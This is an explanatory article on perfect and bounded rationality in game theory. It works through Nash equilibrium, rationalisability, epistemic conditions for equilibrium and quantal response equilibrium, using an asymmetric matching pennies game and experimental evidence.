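# Perfect and bounded rationality in games: what changes when players misjudge one another or fail to maximise

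## What do perfect and bounded rationality mean in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's, or player's, result depends on other players' choices as well as their own. The players may be firms setting prices, candidates deciding how much to spend on a campaign, or a goalkeeper and a penalty taker who must each pick a side. Standard game theory predicts what they will do by assuming that every player makes the best choice available given what they expect of the others, and that these expectations are correct. Perfect rationality means that both assumptions hold and that players have no limit on memory, time or computation. Bounded rationality is goal-directed choice by players who have such limits, and theories of it drop or weaken one or both assumptions.

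### Games, beliefs and expected utility

*Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), defines a strategic game by a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent these preferences, with higher numbers for combinations the player likes better. Everyone chooses once and at the same time, so nobody sees the others' choices first. A player's strategy is their plan for the game. It can be a single action or a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, for example by flipping a coin.

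The best action usually depends on what the others do, so a player needs a belief about them: a probability for each thing they might do. With a belief in hand, every action becomes a gamble. The usual way to value a gamble is by its expected utility, which adds up the utilities of the possible results after multiplying each by its probability:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible results, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u(x) is the utility of result x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the conditions, set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, under which this formula describes a person's preferences. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle. No gamble is infinitely better than another, so for any gamble ranked between a good one and a bad one, some mixture of the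 good and the bad is exactly as attractive. And if the person likes one gamble at least as much as another, mixing each with a third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the ranking. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if comparing values of V, whether or not they calculate them.

An action is a best response to a belief when no other action has a higher expected utility under that belief. The belief may be badly wrong. Someone who carries an umbrella because they are sure of rain is best-responding even if the sky stays clear.

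### The two assumptions as formulas

A game has two players, i and j. Player i's utility is uᵢ(a, c) when i plays action a and j plays action c. Player i believes that j will play c with probability bᵢ(c), and i actually plays a with probability sᵢ(a).

Player i maximises utility if they play only actions that have the highest expected utility given their beliefs about what player j will do. Formally, if sᵢ(a) > 0, then Σ bᵢ(c)uᵢ(a, c) ≥ Σ bᵢ(c)uᵢ(a′, c) for every other action a′ open to i, where sᵢ(a) is the probability that i plays a, bᵢ(c) is the probability i assigns to j playing c, uᵢ is i's utility, and the sums run over all of j's actions c.

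Correct beliefs: bᵢ(c) = sⱼ(c) for every action c open to j.

A maximising player gives positive probability only to best responses to their beliefs, whatever the opponent actually does. A player with correct beliefs expects exactly the frequencies that the opponent produces, whatever the payoffs are. If both conditions hold for both players, we can replace bᵢ with sⱼ in the first condition, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

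Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, also treat equilibrium as rational choice plus an assumption of correct expectations. They point out that rational choice alone yields much less precise predictions.

### An asymmetric game of matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies, two people each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) uses a lopsided version in which one kind of match is worth far more than the other. Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and each cell shows Row's payoff first.

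| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row prefers Top-Left and Bottom-Right, while Column prefers Top-Right and Bottom-Left. No pair of definite actions can be an equilibrium, because in every cell one player gains by switching. From Top-Left, Column gains by switching to Right. Row then gains by switching to Bottom, Column by switching to Left, and Row by switching back to Top.

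That leaves mixed strategies. A maximising player will mix only between actions that are equally good, since otherwise they would take the better one. So each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent.

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's expected payoff from Left is 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, and from Right it is 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. These are equal when p = 1/2.

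Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoff from Top is 10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 9q, and from Bottom it is 1q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. These are equal when 10q = 1, so q = 1/10.

In the only Nash equilibrium, then, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in ten.

Neither assumption alone is enough to give this answer. If both players maximise but may believe anything, Row's best response is Top when Row expects Left more than one time in ten, and Bottom when Row expects it less often. Column's best response is Right when Column expects Top more than half the time, and Left when Column expects it less often. Any of the four cells can therefore occur. If beliefs are correct but the players need not maximise, both might choose by flipping a coin and know that the other does too. Row would then average 3.5 despite knowing that always playing Top would average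 5.5.

### Why Row's prize should not matter to Row

Changing Row's prize changes only Column's equilibrium behaviour. If the 10 in the table becomes any number X above 1, Row's indifference condition becomes Xq = 1, so Column plays Left with probability 1/X. Column's payoffs stay the same, so Row must still play Top half the time to keep Column indifferent.

People often find this hard to believe, so it helps to follow what happens out of equilibrium. Suppose X doubles to 20 while Column still plays Left one time in ten. Top now yields 2.9 on average and Bottom 1.9, so every Row player switches to Top. Column players notice and move to Right, which makes Top less attractive. Row players stop preferring Top only when Column plays Left just one time in twenty. In the new equilibrium, Row's average payoff has risen from 1.90 to 1.95.

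Jack Ochs tested this in an experiment published in 1995. His payoffs were one point lower in every cell, which doesn't change how the actions compare. According to *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002), sixteen subjects played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, always in the same role and against randomly chosen opponents. Ochs varied Row's prize across three games, and Row players chose the action with the prize more often when the prize was larger, which economists call an own-payoff effect. In the game that corresponds to the table above, they chose it about 63% of the time.

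The same 2002 paper lists results from a similar experiment by Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber, with payoffs of 90 and 10 cents in the same pattern. Row chose Top 64% of the time on average, and between 61% and 68% of the time in each of the six sessions. Column chose Left about 23% of the time, compared with 10% in equilibrium. In 2018, Goeree and colleagues cited Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2003 work as part of the evidence that Row tends to choose Top more often than Bottom.

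*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports an exception from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where subjects played a game of this type for 50 rounds. Row players came within three percentage points of an even split. Column players started well short of equilibrium but moved towards it in most of the treatments. The paper suggests that Row players were so close to equilibrium because people from collectivist cultures are better at taking another person's point of view, which Row must do to reach this equilibrium. Two sessions at one university are weak evidence for a claim about cultures, and Row players did depart from equilibrium in a companion game with the prize on Bottom. Still, the result is a reason to think the own-payoff effect is common but not universal. At the other extreme, the paper cites a one-shot experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles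 Holt in which 96% of Row players chose the option with the big prize.

Against a Column who plays Left 23% of the time, Top earned Row about 20 cents a round and Bottom about 8. A maximiser with correct beliefs would therefore have played Top every time, but Row players chose it only 64% of the time. We cannot tell from these choices whether their beliefs were wrong or they failed to maximise. Some Row players may have expected hardly any Left and chosen Bottom as a best response to that mistaken belief. Or they may all have judged Column correctly and picked the worse action about a third of the time. Theories of limited strategic reasoning, such as level-k models, develop the first explanation, and theories of noisy choice develop the second.

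### Simon's "economic man"

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called for a different starting point from the "economic man" of traditional theory. This person has clear and plentiful, if not complete, knowledge of their relevant surroundings. They also have orderly, stable preferences and can calculate which available action ranks highest by those preferences.

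Simon argued that perfect rationality requires the chooser to attach a payoff to every possible outcome, and so to foresee them all. They must also be able to rank any two outcomes or judge them equal. If they maximise expected value, they also need a definite probability for each outcome. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform such computations in real choices that are at all complex. He conceded that introspection could not settle the question, since the unconscious might calculate better than the conscious mind, but he thought the burden of proof lay on those who believed that people make these calculations.

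Herbert Simon proposed replacing global rationality with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity living beings actually have. He gave game theory as an example of global rationality, which real people can only crudely approximate because their ability to compute and predict is limited. One of his suggestions was to search until something good enough turns up, which he later called satisficing. He coined the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957.

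### Selfishness, ignorance and folly

People often call behaviour "not perfectly rational" when it has nothing to do with Simon's limits. The most common mistake is to treat unselfishness as a failure of rationality. Utility stands for whatever a person cares about, which need not be their own money. Osborne writes that the hypothesis that humans are selfish is "not part of game theory".

The ultimatum game is the standard illustration of the difference between maximising money and maximising utility. One player proposes how to split, say, $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down $2 gives up money. But if they would rather both players got nothing than accept such an unfair split, rejecting gives them higher utility, so the rejection is not evidence that they failed to maximise.

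Osborne's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma shows that whether an action is rational depends on what the player cares about. Two players each choose to stay quiet or to inform on the other. Both receive $2 if both stay quiet and $1 if both inform, while a lone informer gets $3 and the other player nothing. For players who care only about their own money, informing is better whatever the other does, so no belief about the other player, even a mistaken one, makes staying quiet rational. Yet in one experiment Osborne cites, only 78% of subjects informed in the last ten of twenty rounds against changing opponents. Either the rest failed to maximise or money was not all they cared about. Suppose each player values a dollar in the other's pocket at α times a dollar in their own. If α exceeds 1/2, staying quiet is the best action whatever the other does, so two perfectly rational players will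 both stay quiet.

The same adjustment also changes the equilibrium of the running game. If Column puts a weight of just 1/20 on Row's payoff, Left becomes more attractive, because Column now gains something when Row earns 10. Row then has to play Top more often to keep Column indifferent. The new equilibrium probability of Top is (1 − α)/(2 − 10α), which is 63% for α = 1/20. This matches Ochs's figure, and both assumptions still hold. A little kindness from Column could therefore explain Row's choices, but it doesn't explain Column's. A selfish Row is still indifferent only when Column plays Left one time in ten, and the Column players in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's sessions chose it more than twice as often.

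Attitudes to risk also make utility differ from money. A cautious person may value $10 at much less than ten times $1, and this changes how often Column must play Left in equilibrium. Row must still play each action half the time. Column earns either 1 or 2, and when Row mixes evenly, both of Column's actions give an even chance of each, so Column is indifferent between them whatever Column's attitude to risk. Goeree and colleagues conclude in their 2002 paper that risk aversion alone cannot account for the own-payoff effect.

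A theorist who may rewrite utilities after seeing the choices can make any choice count as maximising. Osborne's remedy is to check separately whether the subjects are selfish in the setting at hand, since otherwise an experiment tests selfishness and equilibrium at once. Others doubt that preferences are the right explanation. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?*, find perfect-rationality explanations of ultimatum results deficient and offer a sketch, which they call speculative, of how bounded rationality might do better. So rejecting a low offer is compatible with perfect rationality, but that does not settle whether people who reject are weighing utilities.

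A perfectly rational player can lack information but always sees what their information implies. A bidder in an auction, for example, seldom knows what the item is worth to the other bidders. Game theory has long handled this by having the bidder assign probabilities to what the others might know or want, and maximise expected utility over those. Computation raises a different problem, which the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated with an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone is asked to bet money on a remote digit of π. Unlike the bidder, they in one sense lack no information, because the definition of π already settles the answer. Under the theory of subjective probability, they should compute the digit, but that would be a waste if it took more effort than the bet was worth.

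Sources differ on whether perfect rationality requires complete information. The encyclopedia's economic man has complete information about the options, and Simon counted access to information among the limits he wanted to take into account. In a game, it is useful to distinguish a player who lacks a fact but handles the uncertainty correctly from one who cannot gather the facts, remember them or work out what follows from them.

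Bounded rationality is different from irrationality. Simon wrote of "rationality-striving", and the people he describes have goals and pursue them with the means they have. A person who uses a rule of thumb because the exact answer would take all day is behaving sensibly. Someone who, at the same moment, prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent goal to pursue. Simon did not claim that people's shortcuts are always the best available, even for the computing power they have. Researchers still disagree about whether bounded rationality should mean making the best use of limited resources.

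### Which limits undermine which assumption

Limits on computation and time most directly impair maximisation. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who knows the rules perfectly and understands the opponent well still cannot compare all the variations in the time available. Even in small games, a hurried player may misread a payoff or ignore a difference of a few cents.

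Correct beliefs can fail in more ways. A player who learns them from experience needs enough time to gain it and enough memory to keep track of how opponents behaved. In a new game, the player has to reason their way to the right belief, and the computation is circular, because what Row should do depends on what Column will do, which depends on what Column expects Row to do. Crawford and colleagues judge that in many games this reasoning is too complex for people to plausibly carry out, and report that subjects facing a game for the first time tend to avoid it.

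In the running game, comparing Top with Bottom for a given belief takes one line of arithmetic. Finding the equilibrium belief requires solving Row's and Column's problems together. Row's part of the solution, one half, depends only on Column's payoffs, so Row can't find it from their own payoffs alone.

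## When would players' beliefs about one another be correct?

Knowing Column's payoffs helps Row predict Column's choice only if Row also assumes something about how Column reasons from them. The weakest useful assumption is that Column maximises utility given some belief, right or wrong. Adding stronger assumptions one at a time shows how much the players must know about each other for equilibrium to follow.

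### What maximisation rules out

A maximising player only chooses actions that are best responses to some belief about what the opponent will do. For example, such a player never chooses a strictly dominated action, which gives a lower payoff than some other action whatever the opponent does. Staying quiet in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly dominated if the players care only about their own money.

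It is also possible that no belief makes an action the best choice, even though no single alternative beats it against every action the opponent could take. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example with three actions for Row. Top pays 2 against Left and −1 against Right, Bottom pays −1 against Left and 2 against Right, and Middle always pays 0. If Row thinks Left has probability p, Top is worth 3p − 1 and Bottom is worth 2 − 3p. At least one of these is always 1/2 or more, so no belief makes Middle the best choice. Flipping a coin between Top and Bottom yields 1/2 on average against either Left or Right, so this mixed strategy strictly dominates Middle.

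Now suppose the players also believe that the others maximise, believe that the others believe this, and so on without end. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which actions remain possible, and called them rationalisable. An action is rationalisable if it is a best response to a belief that gives positive probability only to opponents' actions that can themselves be justified in this way, and so on at every level.

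With two players, these actions can be found by deleting every action that some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates, then repeating this in the smaller game until no dominated actions remain. With three or more players, Bernheim's definition can leave fewer actions than this procedure, because he requires each player to treat the opponents' choices as independent.

In the following game only one outcome survives.

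| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

1. Centre pays Column one more than Right in every row, so Column never plays Right.
2. Bottom was attractive to Row only because of the 5 against Right. With Right gone, Middle beats Bottom against both Left and Centre, so Row never plays Bottom.
3. Left was attractive to Column only because of the 4 against Bottom. With Bottom gone, Centre beats Left against both remaining rows.
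4. Row now faces Centre for certain and prefers Top, which pays 3, to Middle, which pays 2.

Top and Centre are the only rationalisable actions, so each player can work out what the other will do. The players' beliefs are therefore correct in this game, even though we never assumed they were.

In the last step, however, to play Top, Row must believe that Column believes that Row believes that Column maximises. A little doubt is enough to change Row's choice, because Middle has a higher expected payoff than Top whenever Row thinks the chance of Left is more than one in three. Bernheim did not expect people to check the consistency of their beliefs beyond a finite number of levels. *Epistemic Experiments* (Healy, 2024) cites a 2015 experiment by Kneeland in which 93% of subjects maximised and 71% also believed that others did. The share fell significantly at higher levels of belief.

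### Why matching pennies excludes nothing

In the running game, no action is dominated, so elimination removes nothing. A circular chain of beliefs justifies every action. Row plays Top if Row expects Left, Column plays Left if Column expects Bottom, Row plays Bottom if Row expects Right, and Column plays Right if Column expects Top. All four actions appear in the chain, so all four are rationalisable.

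Every player in this chain maximises and believes that the other does. Yet Row may play Top, expecting Left, while Column plays Right, expecting Top. Row is then wrong about Column, and no further reasoning about Column's rationality would reveal the mistake.

The beliefs that justify a choice can also continue without end instead of forming a circle. Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two people each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, because it never does worse than any other number and sometimes does better. But a player can justify naming 7 by expecting the opponent to name 8, explain the 8 by supposing that the opponent expects 9, and so on. Naming 7 is consistent with rationality because a player with these beliefs is certain of winning.

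Every equilibrium action is rationalisable, but a combination of rationalisable actions need not be an equilibrium. Bernheim concluded that equilibrium play rests on restrictions on what players expect, and that the plausibility of these restrictions depends on the game. Crawford and colleagues add that rationalisability is often consistent with what subjects do, but its predictions may be too vague to be useful. In the running game, it is consistent with Row players choosing Top 64% of the time, but it would have been just as consistent with 5%.

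### Knowing the other player's action or belief

Common belief in maximisation is not enough to guarantee equilibrium, so Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the smallest set of additional things players must know. In their usage, a rational player is one who maximises utility, and to know something is to give it probability 1.

They also distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a teacher privately tells each pupil the date of a test, the date is mutual knowledge, and it becomes common knowledge once the teacher announces it to the whole class.

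Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, since each player is best-responding to what the others actually do.

The players don't even have to think each other rational. In one of the paper's examples, Rowena and Colin each get 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and 0 if they choose differently. They both choose D, and each knows that the other will. Their choices are an equilibrium, although Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is choosing D irrationally.

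This observation cannot apply to matching pennies because, for every pair of choices, one player would gain by switching. Two rational players therefore cannot both know what the other will do. They can at most know each other's beliefs.

Aumann and Brandenburger therefore interpret a mixed strategy as the opponents' uncertainty about a player's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains that theorists disagree about whether to interpret it this way or as describing a player who really randomises. On Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation, Row chooses either Top or Bottom without randomising, and "one half" is the probability that Column gives to Top. They call such a belief about the others' actions a conjecture.

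Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A covers two-player games. If both players know both payoff functions, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Column knows that Row is rational and knows Row's conjecture and payoffs. Every action that Column thinks Row might play must therefore be a best response to Row's conjecture under those payoffs. By the same argument, every action that Row thinks Column might play is a best response to Column's conjecture, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

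The running game illustrates the theorem. Suppose Column thinks Top more likely than Bottom. Column's best response is then Right, and Row, who knows Column's conjecture and payoffs, expects Right for certain. Row's best response to Right is Bottom. Column knows all this and so must be certain of Bottom, which contradicts the starting assumption. Assuming that Column thinks Bottom more likely leads to a contradiction in the same way, so Column must give Top a probability of exactly one half. Since Column then thinks both of Row's actions possible, both must be best responses for Row, which requires Row to give Left a probability of one tenth.

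Theorem A does not assume common knowledge. This was a surprise because many theorists had written that equilibrium depends on it, and Aumann had claimed in 1987 that common knowledge of the model underlies all of game theory. He and Brandenburger withdrew that claim in the 1995 paper. They also report that none of the theorem's conditions can be dropped. It is not enough for the players to be rational if they don't know that the others are rational, or for each to know only their own payoffs.

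Requiring players to know each other's conjectures is a strong assumption. Dekel and Gul point out in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that two people can usually both be certain of something and both be wrong. But players cannot be mistaken about their own conjectures, so if both are certain what Row's conjecture is, they must be right. In effect, Theorem A assumes that each player is right about the other's conjecture.

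However, the theorem does not guarantee that players' beliefs match how often others choose each action. Column may believe that Row will choose Top with probability one half, and Row may know this. Row can still choose either action, since both are best responses to Row's own conjecture. The theorem therefore does not imply that half of a large group of Row players would choose Top. To predict that frequency, a theorist must also assume that Column's conjecture matches how Row players actually behave.

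### Games with three or more players

A third player, Matt, creates two new problems. Rowena and Colin may disagree about what Matt will do. Matt also has to form a conjecture about Rowena and Colin together, and he may believe their choices are linked.

Aumann and Brandenburger show how the second problem can prevent equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and a third player, Matt, makes a choice that doesn't affect their payoffs. He can choose West, which pays him 3 if their coins match and nothing otherwise, or East, which always pays 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each play heads half the time, independently. West then pays Matt 1.5 on average, so he chooses East.

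But suppose Matt believes that each of the other two players is equally likely to play heads or tails, and also that their coins will match three times out of four. West now gives him an expected payoff of 2.25, so he chooses it. All three players are rational, and everyone agrees on how likely each player's choices are, taken separately. All this, including Matt's beliefs, can even be common knowledge. Yet these beliefs do not form an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium the coins would be independent.

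Theorem B rules out such cases by also assuming that the players' conjectures are common knowledge and that the players have a common prior. A common prior means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Card players, for example, give every hand the same chance before the deal, and afterwards their probabilities differ only because they have seen different cards.

If Rowena's conjecture is common knowledge, it must be the same whether she plays heads or tails. Under a common prior, her choice then carries no information about Colin's, so Matt has to treat the coins as independent and choose East. Mutual knowledge of the conjectures is not enough, even with a common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger show that everyone can know the conjectures, know that everyone knows them, and so on for any finite number of steps, while Matt still chooses West.

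According to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023), later papers by Barelli, by Hellman, and by Bach and Tsakas showed that the results still hold under somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge.

### How players might know one another's conjectures

Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows these statistics, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger say they don't want to make too much of this example, and it covers only half of what Theorem A requires. The salesman must also know what she expects of him, perhaps because she has read a guide to dealers' tactics and he knows which one.

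Suppose both players in the running game have seen the record of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's sessions, in which Row played Top 64% of the time. If Column expects Top 64% of the time, Column should always play Right. If Row knows this, Row should always play Bottom, and if Column knows that Row will do so, Column can't go on expecting Top 64% of the time. So the players can learn each other's conjectures from the record only if one of them doubts that the other is rational.

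Conventions are a more promising source of correct beliefs. Where everyone drives on the right, each driver knows what the others will do and what they expect. An agreement made before play can have the same effect. Bernheim notes that if players agree on an equilibrium, nobody gains by breaking the agreement alone, so each has reason to expect the others to keep it.

He also shows how easily such expectations fail. In an example from Thomas Schelling, two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives will generally go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. When a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, there is no obvious place to go. The same problem can arise in games with several equilibria. Even if all three players in a game expect equilibrium play, one may think that the second expects one equilibrium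 and the third another. The best response to that may belong to neither equilibrium.

### Whether players share a prior

The main argument for a common prior, which Aumann made in 1987, is that people with the same information would have the same beliefs. In a card game, the players have the same information before the deal. Dekel and Gul accept a common prior in such cases but object to it where the players never had the same information.

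Suppose two people both know that a certain fact is true, but neither knows whether the other knows it. To describe what they think about each other, a theorist needs four possible states. In the actual state both know the fact, and in each of the next two only one of them knows it. In the fourth the fact is false, which a person who doesn't know the fact must consider possible. Both people know that the fourth state is not the real one, and the theorist includes it only to describe what each thinks the other might think. Yet a common prior would be a set of probabilities that both had assigned to all four states before either knew anything.

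The idea is even stranger in games, because the prior would belong to a stage at which players did not yet know their own strategies, and perhaps not even whether they were rational. Dekel and Gul find it very questionable that such a stage ever exists.

Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have personal utilities but are reluctant to let them have truly personal probabilities, when standard expected utility theory derives both separately for each person. This question raises a difficulty for Theorem B, since Matt's belief that the coins tend to match is such a personal probability.

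Lipman's *Approximately Common Priors* (1995) proves that the common prior assumption is essentially irrelevant to results about what is true in one particular state, as long as those results depend on only finitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs. This does not apply to Theorem B, because common knowledge of conjectures involves infinitely many levels. Anyone who doubts that real people hold beliefs of unlimited depth therefore has a reason to doubt that a common prior could have the effect it has in that theorem.

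Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, drops the common prior and assumes instead that players' beliefs will turn out to be correct once the game is played. He proves that in some games players cannot know both that their beliefs are correct and that everyone is rational, because the two assumptions contradict each other. The assumptions are always compatible in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

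### Dekel and Gul's doubts

Dekel and Gul have some doubts about using Theorem A to justify equilibrium in two-player games, because it needs each player to be certain of the other's conjecture. They have serious doubts about games with more players, because Theorem B needs a "peculiar combination" of assumptions. One can replace the common prior and common knowledge of conjectures with the assumption that all players hold the same conjecture about each player's choice and treat the others' choices as independent. Aumann and Brandenburger mention this version but find it of limited interest, since it assumes the agreement they wanted to derive. Dekel and Gul find this assumption no less acceptable than the common prior. They conclude that economists should be cautious about applications that rely on Nash equilibrium until someone finds a better foundation for it.

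Aumann and Brandenburger could reply that they gave sufficient conditions for equilibrium without claiming that those conditions hold. They describe their framework as a language for discussing what players do and believe, not as advice on what to do or an explanation of why players do it. The conditions are not necessary, since players may "blunder" into an equilibrium without knowing much about anything.

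This reply is fair, but it gives up using the theorems to justify predictions of equilibrium, which is the use that Dekel and Gul were criticising. If the conditions merely describe one way for equilibrium to arise, a theorist who predicts equilibrium still needs a reason to expect it. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) reach much the same view in *Epistemic Game Theory*. They regard such theorems as spelling out the textbook phrase "rationality plus correct beliefs", and conclude that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium behaviour.

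The theorems can still help to diagnose failures of equilibrium. Healy uses Theorem A this way. If two players are not in equilibrium, at least one of the theorem's conditions must be false, and an experimenter can try to find out which.

Brandl and Brandt justify equilibrium without asking what players know. They prove that Nash equilibrium is the only rule for solving games that meets three requirements. An action that is always strictly better than the player's other actions must have some chance of being played. Adding an exact duplicate of an action must make no real difference. And if the same strategies solve two games, they must also solve the game in which the players choose first and a coin toss then decides which of the two games counts. But the proof is about which solutions are consistent across games, so it doesn't explain how Row would come to expect Left one time in ten.

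### What learning would have to show

The other main justification for correct beliefs is experience. Players who play the same game many times may come to expect what their opponents usually do, without knowing anything about those opponents' payoffs, rationality or conjectures.

Bernheim doubted that repetition could justify equilibrium. If players know they will meet again, they are playing one longer game, in which a choice today may be meant to influence the opponent tomorrow. An equilibrium of the longer game need not consist of equilibria of the short one. Experimenters can reduce this problem by matching subjects with opponents at random, as Ochs did.

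Even without such scheming, learning may not lead to equilibrium. Suppose that in each round of the running game both players best-respond to the other's previous action. Play then follows the familiar cycle through the four cells and never settles. Left comes up half the time instead of one time in ten, and each player's forecast is wrong every second round. Bernheim proved that players who adjust this way end up choosing rationalisable actions, or something very close to them, but that they need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

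An argument that players learn correct beliefs has to show that they keep track of how often their opponents choose each action, and that these frequencies settle down even though everyone is adjusting at once. It must also show that players see enough to correct their mistakes, since someone who never tries an action may never find out how others would have responded to it.

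## What changes if players make mistakes but judge one another correctly?

A player who has learned exactly how often an opponent chooses each action can still choose badly. Such mistakes could explain why Row players in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's matching pennies sessions so often chose Bottom, the less profitable action.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) turned this idea into a theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, players don't always maximise utility, but they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they have correct beliefs about how often others choose each action.

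In their 2018 introduction to quantal response equilibrium, Goeree and colleagues trace its model of decision-making to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People tended to pick the stronger one, with some randomness when the two were close. In a game, players compare expected payoffs instead of brightness or loudness, so they often make mistakes that lose them little and rarely make ones that lose them a lot.

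### From random errors to the logit formula

Player i has a belief bᵢ about player j. Write Uᵢ(a) for the expected utility of action a under that belief, which is Σ bᵢ(c)uᵢ(a, c) summed over j's actions. A maximiser picks the action with the highest Uᵢ. A noisy player instead picks the action with the highest value of

Uᵢ(a) + εₐ/λ

where εₐ is a random error, drawn separately for each action, and λ is a positive number called the precision. When λ is large, the errors hardly matter. When it is small, they can outweigh real differences in payoff.

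To get choice probabilities, a theorist must assume something about how the errors vary. The usual choice is an extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because it leads to a simple formula known as logit:

sᵢ(a) = exp(λUᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(λUᵢ(a′))

Here sᵢ(a) is the probability that i plays a, and the sum runs over all of i's actions a′. With two actions, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(λd) to 1, where d is the difference in expected payoff. If λ is 1, an advantage of one point gives odds of 2.7 to 1, so the player chooses the better action 73% of the time. An advantage of five points raises this to 99%. The precision λ is measured per unit of payoff, so switching payoffs from dollars to cents divides λ by 100 without changing behaviour.

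Quantal response equilibrium ties beliefs to behaviour by adding the condition from the definition of Nash equilibrium, bᵢ(c) = sⱼ(c), for both players. Each player therefore knows how often the other will make a mistake, though not when. Row's choice probabilities depend on Column's, and Column's depend on Row's, so an equilibrium is a fixed point, a pair of probabilities in which each is a noisy response to the other. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists.

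If λ is 0, every action is equally likely, whatever its payoff. As λ grows without limit, players' choices approach best responses, and equilibrium play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Many games have several Nash equilibria, but McKelvey and Palfrey showed that following the logit equilibrium continuously from random play at λ = 0 as λ rises almost always leads to just one of them.

Does a noisy player really make mistakes? Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe two interpretations of the errors. They may be slips in working out expected utility, perhaps because processing information is costly. Or they may be real influences on the player's utility that the theorist has left out, such as a fondness for the top row. On that interpretation the player maximises perfectly, and only the theorist sees noise. If each player's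 hidden influences are private and independent of the other's, quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a game in which players don't fully know each other's payoffs. Choices alone can't show which interpretation is right. (Economists have also derived the logit formula from costs of attention or self-control.)

### Matching pennies with mistakes

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. From the payoffs of the running game, Top is worth 10q − 1 more to Row than Bottom, and Left is worth 1 − 2p more to Column than Right. The logit equilibrium solves

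p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

These equations have no neat algebraic solution, but a computer solves them easily.

| Precision λ | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| No limit (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The probability of Top starts at one half, rises to about 0.9 and then falls back to one half. Each player's errors change the other's expected payoffs, so noise does more than scatter play around the Nash prediction.

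Suppose play begins at the Nash equilibrium. Column is indifferent there, so a noisy Column chooses Left half the time instead of the equilibrium 10%. Top is now worth 5.5 to Row and Bottom only 1.5, so Row plays Top much more often. Column then prefers Right and plays Left less often. At λ = 5, play settles with Row choosing Top 70% of the time. Right is then worth 0.4 more than Left, so Column plays Left 12% of the time. This makes Top worth 0.17 more than Bottom, which keeps Row at 70%.

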